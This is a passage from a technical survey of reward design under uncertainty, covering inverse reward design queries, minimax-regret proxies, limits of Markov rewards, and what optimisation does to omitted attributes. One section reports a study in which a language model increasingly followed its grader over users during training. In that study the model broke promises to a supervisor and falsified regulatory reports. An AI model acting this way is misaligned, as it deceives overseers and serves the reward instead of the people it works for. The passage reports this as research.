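Bayesian methods also aim to learn the reward itself. *Active Inverse Reward Design* offers the designer a short menu of reward functions and asks which one leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. It then updates the posterior with the observation model from inverse reward design, treating the menu as the set of functions the designer could have written.

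Ordinary inverse reward design learns only which available option the designer considers best. In the paper's example, a traveller adjusts a flight-booking agent until it picks her favourite flight. Several reward functions lead to that choice, including some that ignore her dislike of overnight flights. A menu of two reward functions that both ignore stopovers can make her compare flights she likes less. One function picks a $6 overnight flight and the other picks an $8 daytime flight. By choosing the second, she reveals that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

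The method picks the menu with the highest expected information gain:

Gain = H(answer) − Σ_r P(r) · H(answer | r)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the method cannot predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the true reward were known, because the designer sometimes makes mistakes. In the earlier lawn example, where w is either −2 or 0 with equal probability, a perfectly reliable answer would provide one bit of information. The expected gain falls to about 0.91 bits when the designer's reliability β is 5, and to 0.13 bits when β is 1.

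The paper also tests feature queries, in which the designer sets the weights of a few features while the method fixes the rest. A designer could do this with sliders and watch how the behaviour changes.

The tests used simulated designers, 20 features and 100 new environments. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small menus led to lower regret in new environments than full inverse reward design, although larger menus did better at first. Choosing menus by information gain worked better than choosing them at random. Building each menu one function at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random menus, with much less computation.

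A single training environment limits what any menu can reveal, however, because the designer judges each function by its behaviour there. Liampas therefore put the same question to a simulated designer in every environment of a batch and let the answer differ between environments. In a comparison using the same way of choosing menus, the single-environment method came close to optimal performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. The batch method did identify it:

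| Setup | Questions needed | Separate answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 batches of 5 environments, 5 questions per batch | 6 | 30 |
| 11 batches of 5 environments, 1 question per batch | 3 | 15 |
| 4 batches of 10 environments, 3 questions per batch | 1 | 10 |

The number of answers is the fairer measure of the designer's effort. Judging a function in ten different environments gave the method more information than judging many functions in one. Liampas also tried asking for a single answer covering the whole batch. The best function on the menu in one environment can be the worst in another, and the posterior failed to settle on one reward function.

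While the reward was uncertain, the risk-averse planner took safe routes and earned much less than a planner that maximised expected reward. This loss disappeared only when the designer's answers had almost identified the true reward. Besides improving a cautious agent's estimates, questions may therefore keep it from staying too cautious to be useful.

In another experiment, Liampas introduced new features with each batch, and the method needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance. But these features had been in the reward function from the start, with their values set to zero in earlier environments. The experiment shows that the method can learn the weights of unfamiliar features, but does not test whether the method can discover a feature missing from the reward function.

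### Showing the designer new environments

Designers often discover a mistake in a reward only when an agent meets an unusual situation. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) try to find these mistakes earlier. Their method proposes a new environment and shows the designer how the agent would behave there. The designer then revises the reward, either by making it work in all the environments so far or by writing a separate function for the new one. The method treats each revision as further evidence about the true reward.

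The method selects the environment that is expected to most reduce the entropy of the posterior over rewards. An environment is informative if plausible rewards lead to different behaviour in it. The current proxy reward is more likely to fail in such an environment, so the method tends to find failures even though it does not search for them directly.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward had six features, such as progress and distance to obstacles. With simulated designers, the method led to significantly lower regret than picking random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

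In another study, He and Dragan asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write rewards over four rounds with each method. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so the researchers counted violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and leaving the road. The rewards written with their method caused the fewest violations on average. In some of the environments that experts rated as the clearest failures, the car narrowly avoided a collision and violated none of the seven criteria, so a search for violations would have missed these cases. The study is small and the driving task is simple, but it tested the method with people instead of only with simulated answers.

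### Wrong and inconsistent answers

With bound queries, a single wrong answer can permanently remove the true reward from the set. Suppose the true lawn weight is −0.5 and the designer wrongly answers no to "Is w at least −1?" The planner then reports that the pavement has zero regret, but its true regret is 0.36. Later questions will not expose the mistake because they concern only values inside the remaining range, so any answer is consistent with the earlier ones. A designer could guard against this by occasionally answering questions about values already ruled out.

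Regan and Boutilier let the designer answer "I'm not sure", which restricts the reward to a small interval around b. They leave wrong answers to future work. Zilberstein and colleagues allow for a margin of error δ. If a person prefers outcome x to outcome y, their algorithm discards only the weight vectors under which x is worse than y by more than δ. In simulations with noisy answers, its estimates had 30% less error than those of a rival method. The two methods needed almost the same number of questions when the answers were perfect.

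Participants in the heart-transplant study answered ten more questions after the main ones, so that the researchers could check the estimated weights. The weights correctly predicted 75.8% of these answers. The figure rose to 91.2% when the researchers accepted errors on pairs whose estimated utilities differed by at most 0.1. Most of the errors were therefore on pairs with similar estimated utilities, where a wrong prediction matters little.

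A Bayesian method never rules out a reward because of one answer. In the lawn example with β = 1, an answer for −2 raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.70, and an answer for 0 then lowers it to 0.48. However, a designer who misunderstands the question and gives the same wrong answer ten times will push the probability of the wrong weight above 0.999. The simulated designers in *Active Inverse Reward Design* made random errors at exactly the rate the method assumed, so the results do not show how well the method works when designers misunderstand a question in this way.

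### Features that nobody listed

All these ways of asking questions can help when the designer has not given a weight to a feature the robot recognises. If the delivery robot recognises wet concrete, it can use a bound query to ask how bad it is to drive on it, and the method of Zhang and colleagues will keep the robot off it until someone gives permission. But if the robot's vision system classifies wet concrete as pavement, questions about pavement, lawn or doorways cannot reveal the problem. The designer could answer each one correctly, and minimax regret could fall to zero, while the robot still planned to drive across the wet concrete.

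An experiment in *Active Inverse Reward Design* shows how misleading this kind of certainty can be. The true reward included interactions between features, but one version of the method assumed a weighted sum of features. Its posterior became very certain, yet its regret in new environments stayed high. The method worked well when its candidate rewards included interactions, even though its questions still used only weighted sums. The first version failed because its candidates left out rewards with interactions, and more questions of the same kind could not have fixed that.

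In the heart-transplant study, 13 participants also explained their choices in their own words, which could have revealed preferences that a weighted sum cannot express. Language models given these explanations predicted at most 79.2% of the participants' later answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. This supports the weighted sum as a model of how people compare the six listed results, but it doesn't rule out that an unlisted result also matters, because the later questions covered only those six.

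Showing the designer how an agent behaves in a new environment can reveal a consideration that every candidate reward omits. For example, a designer who sees a simulated robot leave tracks in wet concrete can object even if they had never thought about concrete before. In the method that He and Dragan describe, the designer then adds a feature, and the method uses all the earlier reward functions to infer weights for the longer list of features.

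For this to work, the simulator has to include wet concrete, the method has to choose an environment that contains it, and the designer has to see enough of the result to notice the damage. The method tends to choose environments where the candidate rewards differ, and they do not differ on wet concrete if they all score it as pavement. For omissions of this kind, choosing environments by information gain may therefore be no better than showing the designer a varied or random selection. He and Dragan acknowledge that the robot may still fail in unanticipated ways if the real world differs drastically from the environments available during development.

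Some omissions will therefore become apparent only after deployment. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents that are unaware of the harm they cause, such as a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box. It proposes that agents learn from users' feedback, or that people change the environment to make the harm less likely. Feedback may come too late if the first mistake is serious, so it works better for harm that can be undone, such as a dirty rug.

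## Choosing one reward for an agent that will optimise it fully

The designer eventually has to stop answering questions, usually while still unsure of some weights. Unless the agent can plan with the whole set of reward functions that are still possible, the designer must then reduce it to one.

### The best reward and the best policy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a reward design problem by the true reward, a model of the world, the set of proxy rewards the designer could write, and a model of how the agent responds to each of them. Suppose the designer knows only that the true reward lies in the reward set R, and that the agent is a perfect optimiser. Let Q be the set of allowed proxies, and m(q) the agent's best response to proxy q. The designer's problem is then:

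min_{q∈Q} max_{r∈R} Regret(m(q), r)

The minimax-regret policy minimises worst-case regret over all available policies. These include every m(q), so the best proxy can never achieve a lower worst-case regret. The best proxy does equally well only if a minimax-regret policy is a best response to some allowed proxy, and the agent chooses that policy if several are tied.

In the wet-concrete example, driving straight across the slab (A), clipping its corner (B) and staying at the depot (C) are worth 10, 7 and 0 under reward 1, and −20, −1 and 0 under reward 2. A robot given reward 1 chooses A, which has a maximum regret of 20, and a robot given reward 2 chooses C, which has a maximum regret of 10. Averaging the two rewards gives A, B and C values of −5, 3 and 0, so the robot chooses B and the maximum regret falls to 3. The best proxy here is a function that the designer knows is not the true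 reward. It still does slightly worse than the best mixture of A and B, which has a maximum regret of about 2.73.

### A curved frontier

How much the designer loses depends on the trade-offs available to the agent. Suppose the robot's day produces two totals: s₁ for parcels delivered and s₂ for how gently it handles them. It can reach any non-negative pair with

s₁² + s₂² ≤ 100

The true utility is s₁ + w·s₂, where w lies between 0 and 1. The edge of the achievable region is a quarter circle, so the robot can raise gentleness from 0 to 3.1 by reducing deliveries only from 10 to 9.5.

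The designer gives the robot the proxy s₁ + v·s₂. Its best response is s₁ = 10/√(1 + v²) and s₂ = 10v/√(1 + v²). The best achievable utility for a true weight w is 10√(1 + w²), so the regret is:

10√(1 + w²) − 10(1 + vw)/√(1 + v²)

For a fixed v, the regret is convex in w, so it is largest at w = 0 or w = 1. It is 10 − s₁ at w = 0 and 14.14 − s₁ − s₂ at w = 1. The two are equal when s₂ = 4.14, which the robot chooses if v is about 0.455.

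| Weight v given to the robot | Deliveries s₁ | Gentleness s₂ | Regret if w = 0 | Regret if w = 1 | Average regret if every w is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.14 | 1.48 |
| 0.455 | 9.10 | 4.14 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 1.06 | 0.73 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 2.93 | 0 | 0.87 |

If the designer forgets to weight gentleness, its weight is zero and the robot produces none. A weight of 0.455 cuts the largest regret from 4.14 to 0.90. No policy can lower it further, because this weight leads the robot to the minimax-regret point of the whole region. The designer doesn't need to hit this weight exactly. Any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 keeps the largest regret below 1.5, because a small change in v moves the robot only a short way along the curve.

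### A flat frontier

Now suppose that each unit of gentleness reduces delivery by one unit, so that s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10, and that w lies between 0 and 2. If the robot uses its full capacity, its regret is s₂ at w = 0 and 10 − s₂ at w = 2. An even split, with 5 units of each, therefore gives the lowest possible maximum regret, which is 5.

The designer knows that split is the safest behaviour, but no weight v reliably produces it. For any v below 1, the robot only delivers, and its regret is 10 if w is 2. For any v above 1, it produces only gentleness, and its regret is 10 if w is 0. At v = 1 every split scores the same, so the largest regret could be anywhere from 5 to 10, depending on how the robot breaks the tie.

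With finitely many states and actions, the set of achievable totals always has flat sides and corners. A smooth curve approximates this set when there are many policies whose trade-offs differ only slightly. The robot's largest regret therefore depends on how far apart the corners are. If they are close together, the robot can end up near the minimax-regret point whichever corner it picks. The delivery robot's original choice between pavement and lawn is much less favourable. The best single reward sends it along the pavement, with a largest regret of 0.81, while crossing the lawn with probability 0.45 would reduce the largest regret to about 0.45.

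### Which policies a reward can induce

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for when a reward function that depends only on the current step can make a given set of policies, and no others, optimal. It must be possible to list permitted actions for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that use only those actions. If two actions are both optimal in a state, so is every way of randomising between them. No such reward can therefore make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

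The same condition rules out some goals that involve no randomness. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) describes a case with two states and two actions, where the two policies that take a different action in each state are acceptable and the two that repeat an action are not. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, so the unacceptable policies are optimal too.

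However, a designer who can set a separate reward for every state and action can induce any policy that does not randomise, by giving 0 for the intended action in each state and −1 for every other action. This may be impossible when the reward must be a weighted sum of a few features. Suppose the robot has only three fixed plans, with totals of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4.5, 4.5), and w again lies between 0 and 2. The third plan has a maximum regret of 6.5, compared with 10 for each of the others, but no weight v makes it the best choice. A reward that penalised every departure from the third plan would induce it. But the designer would have to work out the right plan before writing such a reward, and the reward would offer little guidance in a different environment.

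A designer can find out in advance whether a suitable reward exists. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied tasks defined by a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ranking of behaviours, or a partial ranking of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

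### Randomised rewards

The designer can get around the flat frontier by choosing the reward at random. They toss a coin and give the robot a weight of 0.5 on heads, so that it does nothing but deliver, or 1.5 on tails, so that it produces only gentleness. The expected regret is 5 whether w is 0 or 2, the same as for the even split.

This guarantee holds only before the toss. If the true weight is 0 or 2, the robot is equally likely to incur a regret of 0 or 10. Averaging over tosses makes sense for a large fleet of robots, or for one robot that receives a new reward every day. But a designer who draws one reward and trains one model on it is left with an extreme policy.

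It also matters whether the robot knows the result of the toss. A robot that maximises expected reward and must act before learning its weight will maximise the average of the two functions, which is s₁ + s₂, so the tie returns. A risk-averse robot would only make deliveries, because that always earns 10. It has a reason to hedge only if the toss also changes the reward for deliveries. Suppose the toss decides which total gets a weight of 1.5 and which gets 0.5. Delivering alone then earns 15 or 5, while an even split always earns 10.

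Economists have studied this effect in people's pay. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) model an employee who has two tasks and, unlike the employer, knows which one takes less effort, and so is tempted to concentrate on it. If the employer keeps the employee unsure which task will earn more, a risk-averse employee spreads their effort more evenly but bears more risk. Ederer and colleagues identify settings where the benefit of more even effort outweighs the added risk. Standard reinforcement-learning agents maximise expected reward, so a designer who wanted to use uncertainty this way would have to make the agent risk-averse.

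### Concave rewards and access to the whole set

A reward with diminishing returns removes the tie. If the designer rewards the smaller of the two totals, min(s₁, s₂), the robot's only best response on the flat frontier is the even split. This reward is concave in the totals, so the average of two outcomes scores at least as high as the average of their scores.

The difficulty is that the reward now depends on totals and not on single steps. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, show that goals of this kind cannot be written as one unchanging reward per state and action. They instead turn the problem into a game in which one player chooses the policy and another keeps changing the reward. The example can be rewritten in the same way:

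min(s₁, s₂) = min_{0≤λ≤1} [λ·s₁ + (1 − λ)·s₂]

The second player chooses λ and puts more weight on whichever total is smaller, so the reward shifts towards any feature the agent neglects. At every moment the agent is still solving an ordinary problem with an ordinary reward. If both players adjust gradually, the agent's average behaviour can approach the even split.

The choice of concave function still matters. Rewarding min(s₁, s₂) gives the right answer here only because the range for w happens to be symmetrical around an even split. The function that works for any reward set is the worst-case regret itself, with its sign reversed:

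G(m) = min_{r∈R} [r · m − max_{m′} r · m′]

On the flat frontier, G is the smaller of s₁ − 10 and s₁ + 2s₂ − 20. It is highest at the even split, where it equals −5. An agent that maximises G follows a minimax-regret policy by definition. But G contains every reward in R, so giving the agent G amounts to giving it the whole reward set.

The designer then needs different planning software. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that taking the worst case over a whole trajectory no longer gives an ordinary Markov decision process, because the score may not break down into rewards for separate states. They suggest linear programming, which Regan and Boutilier used for minimax regret. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers the maximin version of the problem, in which the agent may observe and remember its rewards. If the reward set is closed, bounded and contains every average of its members,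 some policy that looks only at the current state does as well as any policy with memory. For other reward sets, the agent may need memory.

Planning with the whole set of candidate rewards is the most direct remedy where it is practical. It doesn't require repeated draws or a risk-averse agent, and it reaches the minimax-regret policy on both frontiers. A designer who must use a single fixed reward should check which corners of the frontier the agent can reach before relying on a carefully chosen weight.

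### When to hand over the mean reward

The choice is simpler for a designer who has a credible prior and cares only about expected utility. They should give the agent the mean reward r̄, provided it is one of the allowed proxies. Value is linear in the reward, so when the agent optimises a proxy q, the expected true value of its behaviour is r̄ · m(q), and a perfect optimiser maximises this when q = r̄.

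On the curved frontier, if every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the mean weight is 0.5. Its largest regret is 1.06, compared with 0.90 for the minimax-regret weight, and its average regret is lower by less than 0.01. Choosing the weight by expected value or by worst case therefore leads to almost the same decision. On the flat frontier, a uniform prior from 0 to 2 has a mean weight of exactly 1, which makes the robot indifferent between all splits. The designer's expected utility is 10 whichever split the robot picks, so the choice of split matters only to a designer who also cares about the worst case.

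This advice can fail when the agent has limited abilities. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues distinguish the reward that guides an agent's learning from the fitness function its designer uses to judge the result. They search a space of reward functions for the one whose agent achieves the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. The best reward function need not be the fitness function, because a limited agent may do better with extra guidance.

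*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and when the nearest worm is farther away than that, it moves at random. Adding a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently led it to explore more systematically. The bonus helped greatly at intermediate planning depths, where it sometimes improved performance as much as two extra steps of planning would. With no planning, the bird acted at random under either reward. At a depth of eight or more, it could always plan as far as a worm, and the designer's reward worked best without the bonus.

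The effect was larger in a second experiment, where the bird could plan without a depth limit but could not see a worm until reaching it. With the designer's reward, it ate fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 600. With the best reward that Sorg and colleagues found, it ate about 7,450. That reward gave the exploration bonus almost seven times as much weight as eating. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked ate about 11,500.

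These designers knew exactly what they wanted. An uncertain designer still aims to maximise r̄ · m(q), but when the agent is limited, the best q may not be r̄. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that changing the reward brings no benefit when the agent is unbounded. A designer who adds a bonus to the reward to compensate for a weak agent should therefore test that reward again with a stronger agent, which may not need the bonus and could pursue it at the expense of the task.

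### Designing for an unpredictable agent

Wu and colleagues study uncertainty about how the agent will respond, rather than about the designer's goal. Their main application is network security, where a defender places decoys to draw an attacker away from real targets. The defender can add reward at certain states, within a fixed budget, and receives a payoff when the attacker reaches a decoy.

In one of their examples, the attacker can go to a target worth 3, or pass a decoy on the way to a target worth 2. If the defender spends its entire budget of 1 on the decoy, both routes are worth 3 to the attacker. The defender then earns 1 or 0, depending on how the attacker breaks the tie. With a slightly larger budget, the defender can make the decoy route strictly better for the attacker.

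The method generalises this idea. Each attacker policy is optimal within some region of reward allocations. The standard approach finds an allocation that is best for the defender if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, but this allocation may lie on the edge of a region. Wu and colleagues instead use a mixed-integer programme to find the optimal allocation furthest inside its region. The allocation's margin is its distance from the edge, measured as the total change in reward. The defender's payoff stays the same however the attacker breaks ties, and even if the attacker misjudges the added rewards by a total smaller than the margin. They prove that such an allocation exists exactly when the defender can reach the best payoff without using the whole budget.

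On a simulated attack graph with 4 units of budget, the standard and robust allocations both earned the defender 0.655 if ties were broken in the defender's favour. If ties were broken against the defender, the standard allocation earned only 0.248, while the robust one still earned 0.655. The difference was small in a six-by-six grid, at 0.433 against about 0.40. The robust allocation also did better against attackers who sometimes chose slightly inferior actions.

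For a designer who is unsure of their own utility, avoiding the boundaries between regions can increase the largest regret. Wu and colleagues prove that a reward function strictly inside a region has only one best response, and that rewards under which a randomised policy is optimal lie on the boundaries. On the flat frontier, v = 1 is the only weight for which the even split is optimal, and it is the kind of boundary point that their method avoids. Moving away from it makes the robot predictable but raises the largest regret to 10. The curved frontier doesn't have this conflict, because every weight has a single best response and small errors in the weight have small effects.

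### Whether trained models best-respond to reward

A trained agent may score well without having learned to pursue the reward. In one case, designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead. This worked well in training but not when the coin was somewhere else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured how far language models act on what they believe will earn reward. They call the automated process that scores a model's output the grader. A model that serves its grader and a model that serves its users behave identically while the two want the same thing, so the researchers made them disagree. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another.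 They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, and compared how often each copy used the first style, f:

Grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't − rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. It matters that the grader and users have conflicting preferences, because a model that learns only the grader's preference might assume that users share it.

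The researchers applied this test to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at four stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its preferences among the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives figures for a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to complete its task. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other describes a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

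| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The assumption that the agent best-responds therefore fits the early model poorly and the late model much better, at least on this task. The researchers found the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. Training that rewards cheating also seems to strengthen the tendency. For one coding style, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 33 points, and a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests had one of 86. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding gaps were only 2 and 15 points.

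The evidence for a trend during ordinary training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may follow its grader in one setting and not in another. The invented documents could also have changed more about the models than their beliefs about the grader. Even so, the results are a reason to choose rewards on the assumption that the agent will optimise them fully. A poorly chosen weight may do little harm while a model follows its reward only loosely, but it can do more if further training makes the model follow the reward more closely. The late model also acted on what it believed the grader would reward, so if a grader measures only how gentle a delivery looks, even a carefully chosen weight on gentleness may produce deliveries that look gentle but aren't.

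## What robustness can and cannot do about things left out

A carefully chosen weight can protect gentleness only if the reward includes a term for gentleness. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies what happens to the things a reward leaves out.

### What optimisation does to an omitted attribute

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i cannot fall below a floor b_i. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of them. The robot then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as possible.

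Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Suppose the robot settles at a state where an omitted attribute k is still above its floor b_k. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering k slightly frees some of the resource, which the robot can use to increase a named attribute slightly. The proxy does not depend on k, so this raises its value. The first state therefore did not maximise the proxy, and the robot would not have settled there.

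Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system starts from a random or chronological ranking, with high diversity and well-being, and optimises a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

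Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Moving resources towards the first two raises the total to 20, when all four are at 5. But if no attribute can fall below zero, the system continues until revenue and quality are 7.07 each and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

A second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describes when the damage has no limit. For any utility level u, any proxy of this kind and any omitted attribute, a low enough floor for that attribute then guarantees that optimisation ends with utility no higher than u. They prove that this happens exactly when, ignoring the floors, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set for every u. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u.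 The condition holds, for example, when each attribute brings less and less utility per unit of resource as it grows, with some further requirements on U and C.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to show that optimisation does harm, because the lowest possible values of the features may still be high. In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y are both at least zero and satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and true utility is their sum. A robot that maximises only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 units of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail under those too.

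Neth's simpler condition is that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. The condition seems easier to check than compactness, since a designer only has to ask whether losing an attribute entirely could ever be worth it. Neither result shows how soon the harm arrives.

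### An attribute whose weight is unknown

Robust methods help when the attribute is in the reward set and only its weight is missing. Let s₁ be the delivery robot's parcels, s₂ its gentleness with them, and s₃ how well it protects the ground it drives on, including wet concrete. None can fall below zero, and the robot can reach any combination with

s₁² + s₂² + s₃² ≤ 100

The true utility is s₁ + w·s₂ + z·s₃, and the designer knows only that w and z each lie between 0 and 1.

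A designer who forgets about the ground leaves z at zero. With a gentleness weight of 0.455, which minimised regret for two attributes, the robot produces 9.10 units of delivery, 4.14 of gentleness and no protection for the ground. Its largest regret over the full range of w and z is 5.04, when gentleness is worthless and the ground matters.

Weights of 0.5 for gentleness and 0.5 for the ground minimise the largest regret. The robot then produces 8.16, 4.08 and 4.08, and its largest regret is 1.89, the lowest any policy can achieve. If a coin toss decides which of gentleness and the ground is worth 1 and which is worth nothing, the best achievable value is 14.14 either way, but a policy chosen before the toss averages at most 12.25, so its average regret is at least 1.89.

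Allowing for a positive weight therefore makes the robot preserve some of the attribute, though it delivers about one unit less than it could have if the ground turns out not to matter. Even a range that is much too low helps. If z is really 10 and gentleness is worthless, the robot that protects the ground has a regret of 51.5, compared with 91.4 for the one that ignores it.

This protection depends on the trade-off being gradual. On the flat frontier, where gaining one unit of gentleness always meant losing one unit of delivery, a weight slightly below 1 preserved no gentleness.

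### An attribute that no candidate reward contains

Suppose the robot's vision system cannot tell wet concrete from pavement, so no reward in the set contains s₃. The true utility is s₁ + w·s₂ + s₃. The planner considers every w between 0 and 1, chooses 0.455 and calculates a largest regret of 0.90. If w is 1, the best achievable utility is 17.32 and the robot's behaviour achieves 13.24, so the actual regret is 4.08. If w is 0, the actual regret is 5.04.

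The loss grows if the robot can push s₃ below zero, for instance by cutting across surfaces and ruining them. Including s₃² in the budget no longer works, because damage would then use up resources when it should free them. Suppose instead that each unit of damage adds ten units to the budget for the other two squares, so with d units of damage the robot can reach s₁² + s₂² ≤ 100 + 10d.

| Floor for s₃ | Deliveries s₁ | Gentleness s₂ | Regret the planner reports | Actual regret if w = 1 | Actual regret if w = 0 |
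|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.10 | 4.14 | 0.90 | 4.08 | 5.04 |
| −10 | 12.87 | 5.86 | 1.27 | 8.59 | 11.27 |
| −30 | 18.20 | 8.28 | 1.80 | 20.83 | 25.94 |

The planner's calculations are correct, and its bound holds for every reward in the set, but the set doesn't include the designer's own reward.

Planning with the whole set instead of a single reward does not help either, because the proof of the first theorem still applies. Every candidate values deliveries, so if the robot takes a little from the ground and spends it on deliveries, its value rises under every candidate and its regret falls. Minimax-regret and maximin agents therefore also lower s₃ to its minimum. Neth similarly argues that several proxies used together can still all miss something that nobody can measure.

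A low reported regret can also discourage the designer from looking for what is missing. Neth compares the cost of finding and maximising the true utility with the proxy's regret, which is the utility lost by maximising the proxy. If a survey of the streets would cost the equivalent of 2 points, a designer who trusts the reported regret of 0.90 will not commission it. But if w is 1, learning about the ground could be worth up to 4.08 points.

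### Errors that omit nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave out whole attributes. Neth objects that proxies can differ from the true utility in other ways. A designer who doesn't know the right weights may add up the attributes, or may measure something else because it is usually correlated with what matters.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) analyses errors of this kind. In its simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and people and the agent each give every state a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees only that the two disagree on at most a share β of the states. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if, as its power to optimise grows without limit, the expected human value falls to the lowest value people give any state.

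If people consider no state perfect, meaning worth exactly 1, a catastrophic set of values can pass the test whenever β allows one error. To construct it, take the state that people like least and have the agent value it at 1. If people do consider some states perfect, the agent must be wrong about all of those and about at least one more, so the threshold is:

β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states)

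This second result assumes that people assign at least three different values. Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, catastrophic values can pass the test, however strict it is, because a very narrow spike at the worst point is enough.

Their example is a railway junction where an agent sets two switches. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
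|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states but still causes the crash. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so the test would have to require an error rate below 0.1% to rule this out.

If the agent must pick a single setting, minimax regret still picks the crash when the designer has the agent's column of values and knows only that at most one of them is wrong. Choosing any of the three safe settings could have a regret of 1, because its true value might be 0 while the crash is worth 1. Choosing the crash has a regret of at most 0.9, which occurs if the crash's value is the error. Knowing which value may be wrong helps much more here than knowing how many may be. If the designer knows that only the crash's value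 is in doubt, the rule sends both trains straight, with a largest regret of 0.1.

Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that values every attribute people value but trades them off differently. This agent at least ends up on the Pareto frontier, where improving one attribute means giving up some of another. But if the possible states are bounded, every point on that frontier, including the one people like least, is the best point for some agent of this kind. In their example, a restaurant's agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. A reward set handles this kind of error well, because limits on the weights also limit how far along the frontier the agent can go.

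Ordinary reward learning can cause errors of this kind. In their work on means and ends, Marklund and colleagues consider people who compare short pieces of behaviour partly by what they expect to happen next. A standard method assumes that people judge only the reward within each piece. With enough comparisons of single steps from the same state, it learns the long-term value of each state and treats that value as the reward. In their three-state example, the agent again stays on the stepping stone, although the learned reward covers every state.

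Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and argues that, under strong optimisation, it is plausibly the default for true utility to fall, possibly without limit, as the proxy rises. The railway example requires the proxy to be wrong specifically about crashes, which would be unlikely if errors fell at random. However, training data contain few crashes, so a learned reward may well be least reliable there.

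### Limiting impact and revising the reward

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to stop the robot from changing anything the proxy omits. If the omitted attributes stay fixed and the proxy values the included ones correctly, any increase in the proxy also increases utility.

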